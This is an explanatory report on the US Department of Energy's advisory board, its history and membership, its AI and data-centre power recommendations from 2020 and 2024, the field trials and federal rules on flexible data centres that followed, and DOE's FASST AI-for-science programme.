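# The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board and the US Department of Energy's plans for AI and computing

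## What is the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, and what can it do?

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (SEAB) is a committee of about 20 outside advisers to the Secretary of Energy, who heads the US Department of Energy (DOE). It studies questions for the Secretary, on subjects that have ranged from shale gas to nuclear weapons plants, and makes written recommendations, but it has no power to make decisions. In 2024 the board issued three sets of recommendations on artificial intelligence (AI), while DOE was proposing a large AI programme called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST).

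DOE handles energy policy and pays for much of the country's research in the physical sciences. It has 17 national laboratories, most of them run by contractors. One part of the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile and works to prevent the spread of nuclear arms elsewhere.

DOE's supercomputers grew out of its nuclear weapons work. In the 1990s the weapons laboratories had to replace physical tests with simulations, so DOE paid the computer industry to develop much faster machines, according to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Report of the Task Force on Next Generation High Performance Computing* (2014). Researchers then used the same kinds of machine to study climate, combustion and astrophysics. DOE also has long experience with what it takes to train a large AI model: thousands of chips working in parallel,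 a great deal of electricity and staff who know how to run such a system. Its energy work is relevant too, because AI data centres strain local power grids.

### From a question to a recommendation

DOE, not Congress, created SEAB. DOE renews the board under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law that requires such bodies to have a charter, a balanced membership and, as a rule, open meetings. DOE's *Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) describes the board's duties as "solely advisory in nature". The charter ran for two years from 26 August 2024, and the board could not have met after that without a renewal. On 18 August 2026, DOE published a notice renewing the board for two years from 26 August, as the policy-tracking service PRIA reported in *Energy Secretary's Board Gets Two More Years* (2026).

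The Secretary closely controls the board. The charter lets the Secretary appoint the members and the chair, for terms of up to two years, and remove any of them at will. Members receive travel expenses but no pay. A DOE employee, the designated federal officer, must approve every meeting and agenda, and may adjourn a meeting in the public interest. The board costs about $400,000 a year to run and takes the time of roughly two staff.

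Advice usually starts with a request from the Secretary. Some members form a working group or task force, sometimes with outside experts, and draft a report. Under the charter, the group must send its draft to the full board for "full deliberation and discussion" and cannot send it directly to DOE. DOE announces the meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and the public can attend and comment. If the board approves the report, it goes to the Secretary.

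The board's public meetings can be short. The Department of Energy's notice *Secretary of Energy Advisory Board* (2024) scheduled about an hour on 16 October 2024 for a roll call, remarks from the chair and the Secretary, a working group's report on tribal and community benefits, and about 15 minutes of public comment. The working group must have done most of the arguing over that report beforehand. Other meetings run longer, such as a five-hour session at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in October 2022, which twelve members attended, according to the Department of Energy's *Summary Minutes of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board Public Meeting* (2022).

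The charter does not require the Secretary to follow the board's advice or respond to it. The Department of Energy's online archive lists about forty board reports going back to 1994 but only one response, to the 2024 report on entrepreneurship at the laboratories. Secretaries may have replied in private or acted without replying. Outsiders usually have to use later budgets and programmes to work out what became of a recommendation.

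### A board that comes and goes

SEAB began in 1990, when it replaced the Energy Research Advisory Board, which dated from 1978. Since then, its existence has depended on whether the Secretary at the time wanted it. SEAB's archive lists nothing between a July 2005 report on the nuclear weapons complex and a July 2011 report on technology transition.

Samuel Bodman, Secretary under George W. Bush, was responsible for most of the gap. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Renewal of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board* (2006) extended the board in March 2006 for only 60 days and named education as its only specific subject. The members approved a final report, on science and mathematics teaching, on 19 May, and the board closed the next day, according to the Department of Energy's *What's New* (2006). In *Bodman Disbands DOE advisory board*, Dawson (2006) quotes Bodman's spokesman, who said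 that White House priorities had already set the department's course and "there is nothing that the secretary wanted from the board".

Burton Richter, a physicist on the board, did not regret its closure. He told Dawson that the board "became useless" in 2005, when DOE's attorney required members to endorse a contentious report on the weapons complex. Previously, they could have presented the report and recorded their dissent. Richter knew of no direct link between that dispute and the closure. The American Ceramic Society's *DOE brings Secretary of Energy Advisory Board back to life* recalled a wide suspicion that the administration had closed the board to keep energy experts at a distance.

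Steven Chu, Barack Obama's first energy secretary, revived the board in May 2010 with 12 members, and it was meeting by September. The board had been closed for four years, but its archive has a six-year gap. The archive also leaves out the 2014 report on supercomputing and the May 2006 report on education, which an older DOE list of publications includes.

The pattern has continued. SEAB did not meet in the first two years of Donald Trump's first term (Clark, 2021, *Granholm names advisers to influential DOE panel*). Secretary Rick Perry then appointed members in two batches in 2019, and the board produced reports on AI in 2020 under his successor, Dan Brouillette. Joe Biden's energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, had a board from September 2021 to January 2025. Chris Wright, Secretary in Trump's second term, announced the next members almost 18 months later, on 9 July 2026.

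### The 2014 supercomputing task force

The 2014 report on supercomputing is a good test of what the board can do, because it recommended something large and specific that DOE later built.

On 20 December 2013 Secretary Ernest Moniz asked the board's co-chairs, John Deutch and Persis Drell, to set up a task force on the next generation of high-performance computing. Moniz wanted to know what problems would need such machines, whether the government should lead their development, and what DOE's part should be. The work had already started, as the task force's co-chairs had met DOE staff in October and had visited Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, for a secret briefing.

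Four board members took part. Shirley Ann Jackson, president of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and Michael McQuade of United Technologies led the group, and the other two were Ram Shenoy of ConocoPhillips and the physicist Steve Koonin. Ten people from outside the board joined them, including some from IBM, Microsoft, Boeing, Raytheon and several universities.

The fastest machines of the time ran at tens of petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). The task force recommended that DOE deliver machines of 1 to 10 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops) by the mid-2020s, in a programme that the NNSA and DOE's Office of Science would run together. It estimated the extra cost at about $3 billion over ten years, plus $100–150 million a year for longer-range technologies and supporting fields such as mathematics and software. In many simulations, moving data already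 took more effort than arithmetic, so the task force also recommended designing memory and communications together with the processors.

AI was a small part of this. The task force wrote that most large-scale data analysis relied on support vector machines, a method for sorting data into classes that neural networks have since largely displaced. Its example of a computer that handled text in depth was IBM's Watson, which had won a quiz show. However, the task force expected future supercomputers to include processors built for neural networks.

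DOE then built three exascale computers: Frontier at Oak Ridge, which passed one exaflop in 2022, followed by Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore. All three met the task force's speed target, and the Office of Science and the NNSA shared the development programme, as the task force had advised. DOE justified the programme mainly by simulation, but the machines are also well suited to AI because they get most of their speed from graphics processors, the type of chip also used to train AI models.

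The task force caused less of this than the sequence suggests. It cited a 2010 report by another group of DOE advisers on the opportunities and challenges of exascale computing. DOE already had a procurement programme, CORAL, for machines of about 200 petaflops, and was paying companies to research exascale parts. In March 2014, five months before the task force finished, Patricia Dehmer of the Office of Science described telling a House subcommittee that her office was pursuing exascale, according to minutes from the Department of Energy (2014). The minutes also show that Roscoe Giles, one of the ten outsiders on the SEAB task force, was chairing DOE's standing committee on scientific computing.

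In November 2014, three months after the report, DOE asked the standing committee to review a conceptual design for its exascale programme, according to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Exascale Computing Initiative Review* (2015). DOE could hardly have developed such a design from scratch in that time. But the task force described the government's exascale programmes as "still in the formative stages", so it may have had some influence on them. It gave Moniz a deadline, a price and the backing of prominent outsiders for something his officials already wanted. That can help in a budget fight, but whether it changed the outcome here is unknown.

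### Who gives the advice

Granholm's board had very different members from Wright's. Its chair was Arun Majumdar, a Stanford professor who had been the first director of DOE's agency for high-risk energy research, and its vice-chair was Madelyn Creedon, a former senior NNSA official. Twenty-one people served between 2021 and 2025, according to the board's *Observations and Recommendations*. They included a vice president of the steelworkers' union, heads of utilities, a battery executive, university scientists and people from environmental and housing non-profits. None of the members in Clark's 2021 list worked for an AI developer or a maker of AI chips, although the board later wrote the three AI reports of 2024.

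Nearly all of Wright's 20 members come from business. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces Newly Appointed Members* (2026) names Vladimir Troy, vice president of AI infrastructure at the chip company NVIDIA, and Tag Greason, co-chief executive of QTS Data Centers. The co-chairs are Scott Strazik, who runs the turbine and grid equipment maker GE Vernova, and John Addison, formerly of the oil trader Vitol. In *DOE unveils new members of Chris Wright's advisory board*, Acharya (2026) counts at least six members from oil and gas, including executives of Chevron, Cheniere and Marathon. Coal, nuclear power and renewable energy each have a chief executive or founder on the list. Koonin, who served on the 2014 task force and is now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, is the only member DOE lists with a research post. Nobody on the list comes from a union or a national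 laboratory.

Such a board raises concern because its members' firms could gain from its advice. NVIDIA would profit if DOE bought more AI computers, QTS if data centres got grid connections sooner, and GE Vernova if utilities ordered more turbines. The day before Wright announced the board, DOE said it had finalised a $3.26 billion loan to a subsidiary of American Electric Power, whose chief executive, Bill Fehrman, is one of the board's 20 members. The new board cannot have advised on that loan, so the loan is not evidence of misconduct, but it shows how much business a member's company may have with the department. AI will bring more such business. DOE leads the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme that Trump ordered in November 2025, and DOE's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) credits the programme with billions in public-private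 partnerships.

Wright says the members' "diverse backgrounds and expertise will be invaluable". He has a point, since people who build data centres know things about power contracts and chip supply that a professor of aeronautics does not. Mixed interests are not new either. Granholm's board urged DOE to put money into long-distance power lines while Michael Skelly, the head of a company that develops them, was a member. An IBM participant sat on the 2014 task force that endorsed CORAL, and IBM then built CORAL's two largest machines.

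Academics and, under Granholm, a union official sat on the earlier boards and could object when an executive had something to sell. Wright's board has few such members. The charter also allows members to serve either as special government employees, who are covered by federal conflict-of-interest law, or as representatives of an interest, who largely are not. DOE did not give each member's status in its announcement.

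There is little SEAB advice to judge so far. In late November 2026, the only SEAB item on the Department of Energy's *Learn more about Advisory & Citizen Boards* page was the July announcement of the board's members. The page mentioned no meetings or work on AI, but it does not list every meeting, so the board may have met.

In February 2026 DOE named the 21 members of a new Office of Science Advisory Committee, which is separate from SEAB and appointed by the Under Secretary for Science. The members include William Dally of NVIDIA, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind and Michael Mahoney, who works on AI at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Adds AI Experience to New Science Committee* (2026). The committee scheduled its first meeting for March and its second for 17 July, eight days after Wright announced the new SEAB. It has more technical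 expertise in AI than SEAB because it has working researchers where SEAB has executives.

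## What did the board advise on AI in 2020 and 2024?

SEAB advised two administrations on AI, and both times it recommended that DOE set up a central organisation for its AI work. In 2024 it also gave more specific advice on how to supply AI data centres with electricity, and several of those ideas have since been tested in field trials or included in federal rules and emergency orders.

### The 2020 report

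In October 2019 Rick Perry asked the board how DOE could best use AI in its energy, science and security work. Two members led a working group: Samantha Ravich of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, and Thomas Rosenbaum, president of the California Institute of Technology. Ten outsiders joined them. The group sent questions to offices across DOE and met staff from four of the 17 national laboratories.

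The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's August 2020 report on AI and machine learning describes three problems. DOE had no system for sharing data, models and results, so "every AI project has to start anew". Cybersecurity was a secondary concern in AI projects. DOE and the laboratories offered AI specialists no clear career path, and scientists reported having to become AI experts just to do their own research.

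The group's main recommendation was a "DOE-wide AI Capability". This organisation would track AI projects at all the laboratories, including the weapons laboratories, advise them on tools, run a central data store and spread good security practice. The group also wanted a formal AI career structure, and rules on which data to collect and keep, so that individual researchers would not make those decisions.

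DOE had meanwhile created an Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office. Its director, Cheryl Ingstad, replied to the group's draft in an April 2020 letter. Ingstad agreed with much of the draft and thought the proposed organisation matched the new office's mission. But the letter also warned that centralising the work could separate AI specialists from the people who understood the grid or the networks they were meant to help, and asked what authority the office should have. The group appended the letter to its final report, but its recommendations did not settle whether the office should become the new organisation or work alongside it.

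### The July 2024 memo on AI

A different board gave the next advice in 2024, after Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on safe AI, assigned DOE new tasks. Jennifer Granholm asked SEAB how the department should organise itself to carry them out, and the board answered on 30 July 2024 with a four-page memo, *Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence for the U.S. Department of Energy* (2024).

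The board saw five strengths in DOE:

- It has the largest computing facilities in the federal government, and outside scientists can compete for time on some of them.
- It is the largest funder of research in the physical sciences.
- Its laboratories are spread across the country and could serve as regional hubs.
- It has national security duties, in nuclear weapons and elsewhere, for which AI could be useful.
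- It had over $100 billion for competitive energy grants, so it could try out AI in choosing sites and getting permits for real projects.

The board qualified the first of these, acknowledging that private companies now had more computing power than the national laboratories, which had mostly used their machines for physics simulations. If so, DOE could not expect to lead in AI through computing power alone and would have to rely more on what companies lack, such as its scientific data and classified work.

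The board suggested that DOE create an organisation, perhaps a small team, called "AI for US Competitiveness and Security". It would coordinate AI work across DOE, deal with other agencies, and work with universities and companies on AI that uses less energy. The board gave five conditions for success: a clear mission with ways to measure progress, staff as good as the best outside DOE, enough money to attract further investment, a leader who understood the field and could build a team, and personal support from the Secretary.

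Those conditions would suit almost any new government office. The board's advice on staffing was more pointed. It wanted DOE to hire outsiders who would challenge the laboratories' own scientists. It also suggested that the Secretary form a small advisory group of AI experts, which made sense because none of the board's members came from AI developers or chip makers.

DOE had already launched an Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies in December 2023 to coordinate its AI work. The board mentioned neither that office nor its own 2020 report, which had recommended something similar.

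The board's advice on guardrails was mostly about access. Some computing and data would stay restricted to people with security clearance. In less sensitive fields, such as climate prediction, DOE would open part of its computing to outside researchers, buy machines suited to AI, and publish datasets and algorithms for anyone to use. Work on DOE's machines would have to meet the standards of the executive order. The board also wanted DOE to consider whether a project might increase inequity or bias, cause social unrest or endanger national security and, if so, to refuse it or add protections. It did not explain who would decide this or how.

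The memo contains no programme of AI safety research, and no plan to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

### AI for permits and grid connections

Granholm also asked how AI could speed up approvals for clean energy projects. The board replied in December 2024, after two months' work, with *Recommendations on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Clean Energy Deployment*. In 2023, projects totalling 2,600 gigawatts were waiting for grid connections. Engineers spend most of a connection study setting up the model and interpreting its results, and the board thought AI could help with both. It also reported one interviewee's estimate that AI could take a year off a typical 4.5-year federal environmental review. This estimate is weak evidence because the board gave no trial results and described companies' efforts so far as mostly exploratory. Its interviewees included Microsoft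 and three renewable energy developers, but no permitting agency outside DOE. Its seven recommendations were sensible and fairly general: a shared data platform, help from the laboratories, funding, pilot projects, joint research with industry, public outreach, and tools that assist experts without replacing them.

### Electricity for data centres

The board's other report of 30 July 2024, *Powering AI and Data Center Infrastructure*, dealt with a more urgent problem, the supply of power to new data centres. The largest each need 300 to 1,000 megawatts (MW), and their owners want it sooner than local grids can provide it. The board consulted cloud companies, data centre developers, equipment suppliers and utilities, according to its January 2025 summary of its work, and sorted its advice into three tracks.

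The first track was about AI's own energy use. The board recommended that DOE build an AI testbed on the scale of a data centre, where researchers from the laboratories, universities and companies could develop ways to train and run models with less energy. DOE had worked with industry in a similar way on supercomputers. The testbed was meant to improve energy efficiency, so it would not have filled the gap on safety testing.

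Another track covered new generation, storage and grid equipment. The board wanted DOE to start by assessing the cost, reliability and supply of equipment that could serve data centres without harming existing customers. In the longer term, it wanted DOE to support laws that reduced the risk of investing in new technologies, and to give technical help to data centre owners willing to make long-term commitments to those technologies. These included nuclear, geothermal, long-duration storage, hydrogen fuel cells and carbon capture, most of which would take years to make a difference.

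The remaining track, flexible operation, could work much sooner. The board gave the example of a grid that can serve a data centre for 350 days a year but not for the other 15, when demand peaks. Grid planners normally assume that a data centre needs full power at all times, so they make it wait for new lines or power plants. If the data centre could do without the grid on those 15 days, it could connect straight away.

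A data centre with a constant load of 500 MW would use 180,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) over 15 full days, about 4% of its use for the year. The owner could shut down for those days, move the computing elsewhere or generate power on site. Even a complete shutdown could be worth it if it let the data centre connect a year earlier. That would gain 350 days of computing, about as much as the data centre would lose to 15-day annual shutdowns over 23 years.

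The burden would often be smaller, because grids tend to run short for only a few hours at a time. If the shortage lasted four hours on each of the 15 days, the data centre would have to replace or give up 30,000 MWh, or 0.7% of its annual use. A battery that recharged overnight could cover that, but a four-hour battery would hold only about 1% of the energy needed to run the site for 15 days without grid power.

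The board found that almost no US data centre operated flexibly at the time, despite these potential gains. It recommended that DOE bring utilities and data centre companies together, and that the Secretary work with other agencies and industry on a standard way to classify the services large customers could offer the grid. It also raised the emergency use of data centres' backup generators. DOE publicised the report on 22 August 2024 with a guide to the help it already offered utilities and data centre owners, according to the American Public Power Association.

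### Trials since 2024

A field trial has shown that flexible computing works in a data centre, at least on a small scale. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, the first with AI chips, which took place in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix in May 2025. Software from Emerald AI controlled a cluster of 256 graphics processors. On two days, during a local utility's peak hours, the software had to cut the cluster's power by 25% and hold it there for three hours. It succeeded both times, and it met its targets in all 33 of the trial's experiments.

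The software relies on labels that show whether each job can slow down by up to 10%, 25% or 50%, or not at all. It predicts how each job will respond to less power, then lowers the chips' power limits, pauses some jobs or gives them fewer chips, but leaves alone any job that can't slow down.

The result therefore depends on the mix of jobs. The researchers chose four mixes with their industry partners. In the least flexible one, 14 of the cluster's 32 machines ran jobs that could not slow down. A data centre that mainly answers live requests from users might have much less to cut.

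Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) ran a second set of trials, reported in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, on a 130-kilowatt (kW) cluster in London over five days. The grid company National Grid and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organisation, sent the cluster 22 requests to change its power use, some without warning. The requests included more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met them all. In a replay of a British power failure from 2019, it cut its use by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests it held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours.

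The London cluster kept its most important jobs running at nearly full speed by slowing or delaying the others. Williams and colleagues list its jobs as training, fine-tuning and batch processing. They tested live requests separately, using two 60 kW clusters in Virginia and Chicago. When they limited the power in Virginia for three hours, the system automatically sent about a tenth of the requests to Chicago. Users of the Virginia cluster would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to start. The requests came from a benchmarking tool, not from real customers.

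These are good results for the technique, but a 300 MW data centre would be about 2,300 times the size of the London cluster and would also have large cooling systems to manage. The longest cut lasted ten hours, so the trials are better evidence for short peaks than for whole days without the grid. Most of the authors work for Emerald AI, which has an interest in the outcome, although the utilities and EPRI set many of the tests. Williams and colleagues thank V. Troy of NVIDIA for help with the paper. This is presumably Vladimir Troy, whom Chris Wright named to SEAB the following month.

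If flexibility does work at full size, it could matter a great deal. Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that the US grid could take up to 100 GW of new data centres without extensive new construction if they cut their power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. For the 500 MW data centre, that would mean giving up 25,000 MWh, or 0.6% of its annual use. (Colangelo and colleagues describe 200 hours as far less than 1% of the time, but it is 2.3% of a year.)

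### A shared vocabulary

The lack of a taxonomy like the board's was an obstacle. In the EPRI Journal (2026), a participant in EPRI's discussions describes a "circular loop". Utilities said that flexibility could earn a faster connection and asked data centres what they could offer. The data centres replied that they first needed to know what the utilities wanted.

EPRI launched Flex MOSAIC, a voluntary classification, in March 2026 to solve this. EPRI says it describes a large customer's flexibility by how much notice the customer needs, how far it can cut its power, how quickly, for how long and how often, and when it is available. A utility could use these terms to state the 15-day problem as a specific request. The London trial used the framework to design its tests.

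This is close to what the board had asked for, except that an industry body led the work, whereas the board had wanted the Secretary to lead it. DOE also sponsored its own taxonomy in *Characterizing Large Loads* (Fitzmaurice, Tacke and colleagues, 2025), written at Idaho National Laboratory for the department's Grid Deployment Office. There is no known link between either project and the board's advice. In June 2026, utilities and data centres were still looking for common operating guidelines, according to *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026).

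### Rules for flexible customers

A data centre has little reason to be flexible unless it gets something in return, such as an earlier grid connection. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, strongly influences such terms. In December 2025 it ordered PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, to create several new services, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*. One was a "non-firm" transmission service, which the operator can interrupt when the grid is short of capacity.

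In October 2025, Wright directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting large customers, according to the Troutman Energy Report. He proposed that data centres willing to cut their electricity use should go to the front of the queue, with studies taking as little as 60 days. Latitude Media reported that FERC declined to require this and left the details to grid operators.

On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for large customers. It asked them to consider services for customers who can cut their electricity use, and temporary service for those waiting for grid upgrades, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders did not themselves change any operator's rules.

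The Southwest Power Pool, which runs a grid in the central United States, already had an arrangement similar to the board's 350-day bargain. In June 2026 FERC approved the pool's plan to give large customers non-firm service for up to seven years while it upgrades the network, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

PJM wanted to be able to cut off large customers who had not brought matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On 16 November PJM proposed instead to study new data centres and new power plants together in a one-year review. Other operators' proposals emphasise flexibility more (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely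 watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counts five different plans, so a data centre's reward for flexibility may depend heavily on where it is.

### Backup generators in emergencies

The board's advice on using backup generators, unlike most of its advice on power, did not need money or the agreement of companies and regulators. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order power plants and other equipment to run in an emergency. Data centres keep generators in case the grid fails, and switching to them during a shortage can leave more power for everyone else while the data centres' computers keep running. DOE estimated that the country had more than 35 GW of unused backup generation, Click2Houston (2026) reported.

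Wright first used the power in this way during a winter storm in January 2026. He wrote to grid operators on 22 January asking them to be ready to use backup generators, and two days later he issued an order for Texas, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid* (2026). The department's *Order No. 202-26-01* let the Texas grid operator call on generators at data centres and other large sites as a last resort before cutting customers off. It exempted hospitals, emergency services, water plants and similar sites.

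On 26 January the Department of Energy (2026) then gave the same authority to PJM and to Duke Energy in the Carolinas. PJM received it again for three days in May and three more in early July, when it expected demand to pass its 2006 summer record. The July order covered sites with a peak load of at least 50 MW, and PJM could have them disconnected from the grid where the law allowed, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026).

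PJM had this authority for about 12 days in the first seven months of 2026, close to the 15 days in the board's example. That count includes the January order, which ran to the end of that month. But an operator had to try its other options before calling on the generators, so the orders do not show that any data centre left the grid.

Many of the generators covered by the orders burn diesel. Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, reported that the orders could expose nearby communities to dangerous pollution. The Texas order required operators to follow environmental monitoring and reporting rules only as far as was feasible in the emergency.

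The orders also do not help new data centres to connect. Under the Texas order, a backup generator could not count as a "capacity resource", meaning supply that a grid operator can plan on. A data centre wanting to connect on the board's 350-day terms would still need an agreement with its utility.

Wittenberg called Wright's approach novel, although SEAB had raised the idea 18 months earlier. In the Texas order, Wright cited Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which recommended using existing backup power, but he did not mention SEAB.

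## What was FASST, and did the board's advice shape it?

FASST was DOE's 2024 plan to build very large AI models for science, energy and national security. Scientists at the national laboratories had worked out most of it before SEAB gave its 2024 advice on AI, so the board did not originate the programme. The board's advice may have helped a little, but the evidence for that is weak.

### The laboratories' plan

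Rick Stevens, who heads computing research at Argonne National Laboratory, was one of FASST's architects. He writes in *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology* that DOE and the laboratories had been collecting ideas since 2019, when they held town hall meetings called AI for Science. In 2020 DOE's standing committee on scientific computing, which is separate from SEAB, recommended a major programme in the field. The laboratories ran more workshops in 2022 and published the results in May 2023 as a report on AI for science, energy and security. Over 1,300 researchers contributed to these efforts.

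AI had improved a great deal between the two rounds of meetings. Companies had released capable language models, AI had predicted the structures of vast numbers of proteins, and DOE's first exascale computers were arriving. The organisers built the 2022 workshops around six uses of AI that cut across the sciences:

- designing materials and molecules with chosen properties
- running robotic laboratories
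- replacing slow simulations with faster approximations
- writing software
- controlling complex systems such as reactors and power grids
- working with scientific knowledge through foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks

The third of these shows why supercomputing experts were so interested. An AI model trained on the results of a simulation can approximate such results with much less computation. Stevens gives a speed-up of 1,000 times, which would let an exascale computer do the work of a machine 1,000 times as powerful.

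The laboratories also had support in Congress. When Stevens testified to the Senate energy committee in September 2023, the committee's chair, Joe Manchin, said that federal agencies with an AI problem "look to the DOE and its labs for help", according to a transcript by Rev (2023).

Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October and directed DOE to work with outside partners on foundation models for science and energy, and to set up an office to coordinate emerging technologies across the department and its laboratories. DOE opened the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies (CET) that December under Helena Fu. CET covered AI, biotechnology, microelectronics and quantum science, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE’s Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024).

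### What DOE proposed

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at an AI exhibition in Washington. Turk asked the audience to imagine something like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", as reported in Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. On 16 July DOE published a roadmap, which it introduced in the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The programme had four parts, or "pillars":

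- **Data.** DOE would convert its scientific data, both classified and unclassified, into a form suitable for training AI.
- **Computing.** It would work with industry to build supercomputers for AI that used less energy.
- **Models.** It would use the data and computers to train safe and trustworthy models for science.
- **Applications.** It would adapt the models to problems such as batteries, cancer drugs and the nuclear stockpile. Some would direct robotic laboratories, whose experiments would produce data for the next models.

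DOE also claimed that FASST would make AI safer. Large models can develop abilities that nobody trained them to have, which researchers call emergent behaviours. DOE argued that it would learn to predict and manage these behaviours by building such models itself.

This is plausible up to a point. An agency that trains its own model can examine the training data and every intermediate version, and companies rarely give outsiders that much access. But Fu told Axios that FASST was less about the general models behind chatbots than about models that had learned the language of biology, chemistry or physics. Lessons from a model of battery materials might not apply to a commercial model that talks to people and acts on their computers. DOE described no experiments that would settle whether they do when it announced the roadmap.

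Stevens gave the clearest idea of the programme's size in a late-May talk to the standing committee on scientific computing. DOE would need about 2,000 more staff, with about 100 people to develop and evaluate each model, according to FYI's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024). His 11 examples of possible models, from particle physics to the electric grid, would alone occupy about 1,100 people. Building the models could "completely consume" the Office of Science's two exascale computers, so DOE would need more machines to leave room for other researchers. Perhaps 200,000 researchers would use the finished models each day.

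DOE did not have the money for this. The executive order had given it the task but no new funds. For 2025, DOE had requested $455 million for AI projects, 53% more than it spent in 2023. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy, told Axios that FASST would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years.

### Did the board shape it?

SEAB presented its AI memo on 30 July 2024, twelve weeks after DOE announced FASST and two weeks after the roadmap. CET had been open for seven months. The board mentioned neither in the memo.

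However, the board had probably written some of the memo much earlier. It had an AI working group by December 2023, when DOE scheduled an update from the group for a public meeting on 16 January, which DOE then cancelled. In the memo's opening paragraph, the board refers to a report on AI and the grid that DOE "has been asked to issue" within 180 days of the executive order. That deadline was 27 April 2024, so the paragraph was out of date by July. The board's suggestion that DOE create an organisation to coordinate AI would also make more sense in a draft written before CET opened. DOE officials could therefore have heard the board's ideas before they announced FASST.

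Even so, they would have heard them too late to get the basic idea from the board. By the time of the executive order, the laboratories had already published their report and Stevens had testified to the Senate. A former congressional staffer told Axios that the laboratories' 2023 briefings had included discussion of tens of billions of dollars.

The board may instead have got some of its ideas from the laboratories. On 26 October 2023, four days before the executive order, Stevens and two other laboratory scientists were due to brief the board on AI, with Fu as moderator, according to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *SEAB Public Meeting Agenda* (2023). Speakers from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Stanford were to follow. The board was then due to discuss AI with Jennifer Granholm for half an hour, which was an opportunity to influence the Secretary before FASST. In the memo, the board cited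 a "DOE report on AI", possibly the laboratories' 2023 report, as showing that the department's computers could handle such work.

In its report on powering data centres, the board asked DOE to expand FASST, which DOE had already announced. The working group behind the report was new in spring 2024 and had until June to make its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *DoE Unveils Risks for AI Use in Energy Sectors*.

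In August the Department of Energy (2024) said it was "actively engaging" on the 16 recommendations in the power report, which did not commit DOE to adopting any of them. DOE's archive contains no formal response to the board's advice on AI, though DOE may have replied privately.

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board claimed no credit for FASST. Its January 2025 summary of four years' work described all three of its AI reports but didn't mention FASST or CET. The board would have had good reason to mention them if it thought it had helped create them.

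DOE's standing committee on scientific computing is more likely than the board to have influenced the programme. It recommended a major AI effort four years before FASST, and its members knew the supercomputers and the people who ran them.

### What the public told DOE

On 12 September 2024 CET asked for public comments on how to carry out FASST. The Department of Energy (2024) asked about all four pillars, as well as staffing and governance. Its questions included how DOE should divide computing time between training large models and other uses, whether it should publish its scientific models given the security risks, and what it should consider when testing whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

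The Software & Information Industry Association, which represents nearly 400 companies, wanted DOE to make much more use of commercial cloud computing. SIIA (2024) argued that FASST could not otherwise reach its intended size, and that many foundation models were available only on commercial clouds. It advised DOE to use several suppliers and insist on common standards, to avoid depending on one supplier. SIIA's members include software and platform companies, so some of them could have gained from this advice. But the argument about size is a good one, since Stevens thought the models could use up both of the Office of Science's largest computers.

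Consumer and internet groups emphasised public ownership more. Public Knowledge's *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024) supported FASST as a way to build the government's own expertise, and public infrastructure "at every level of the technology stack". Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wanted the programme to be "public" by default, and stressed open-source software and competition. DOE would have found it hard to satisfy both these groups and SIIA fully. Renting computers would have let it start sooner, but would have left a public programme dependent on private suppliers.

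Two respondents focused on safety. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) wrote about data governance, the security risks of publishing models, and safety tests for models that could affect biosecurity. In its *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, answered only the questions on open-source models and safety tests. These questions mattered because FASST could have added to the dangers it was supposed to study. DOE would train powerful models of chemistry and biology and decide which to publish, while also testing whether AI could help people make weapons.

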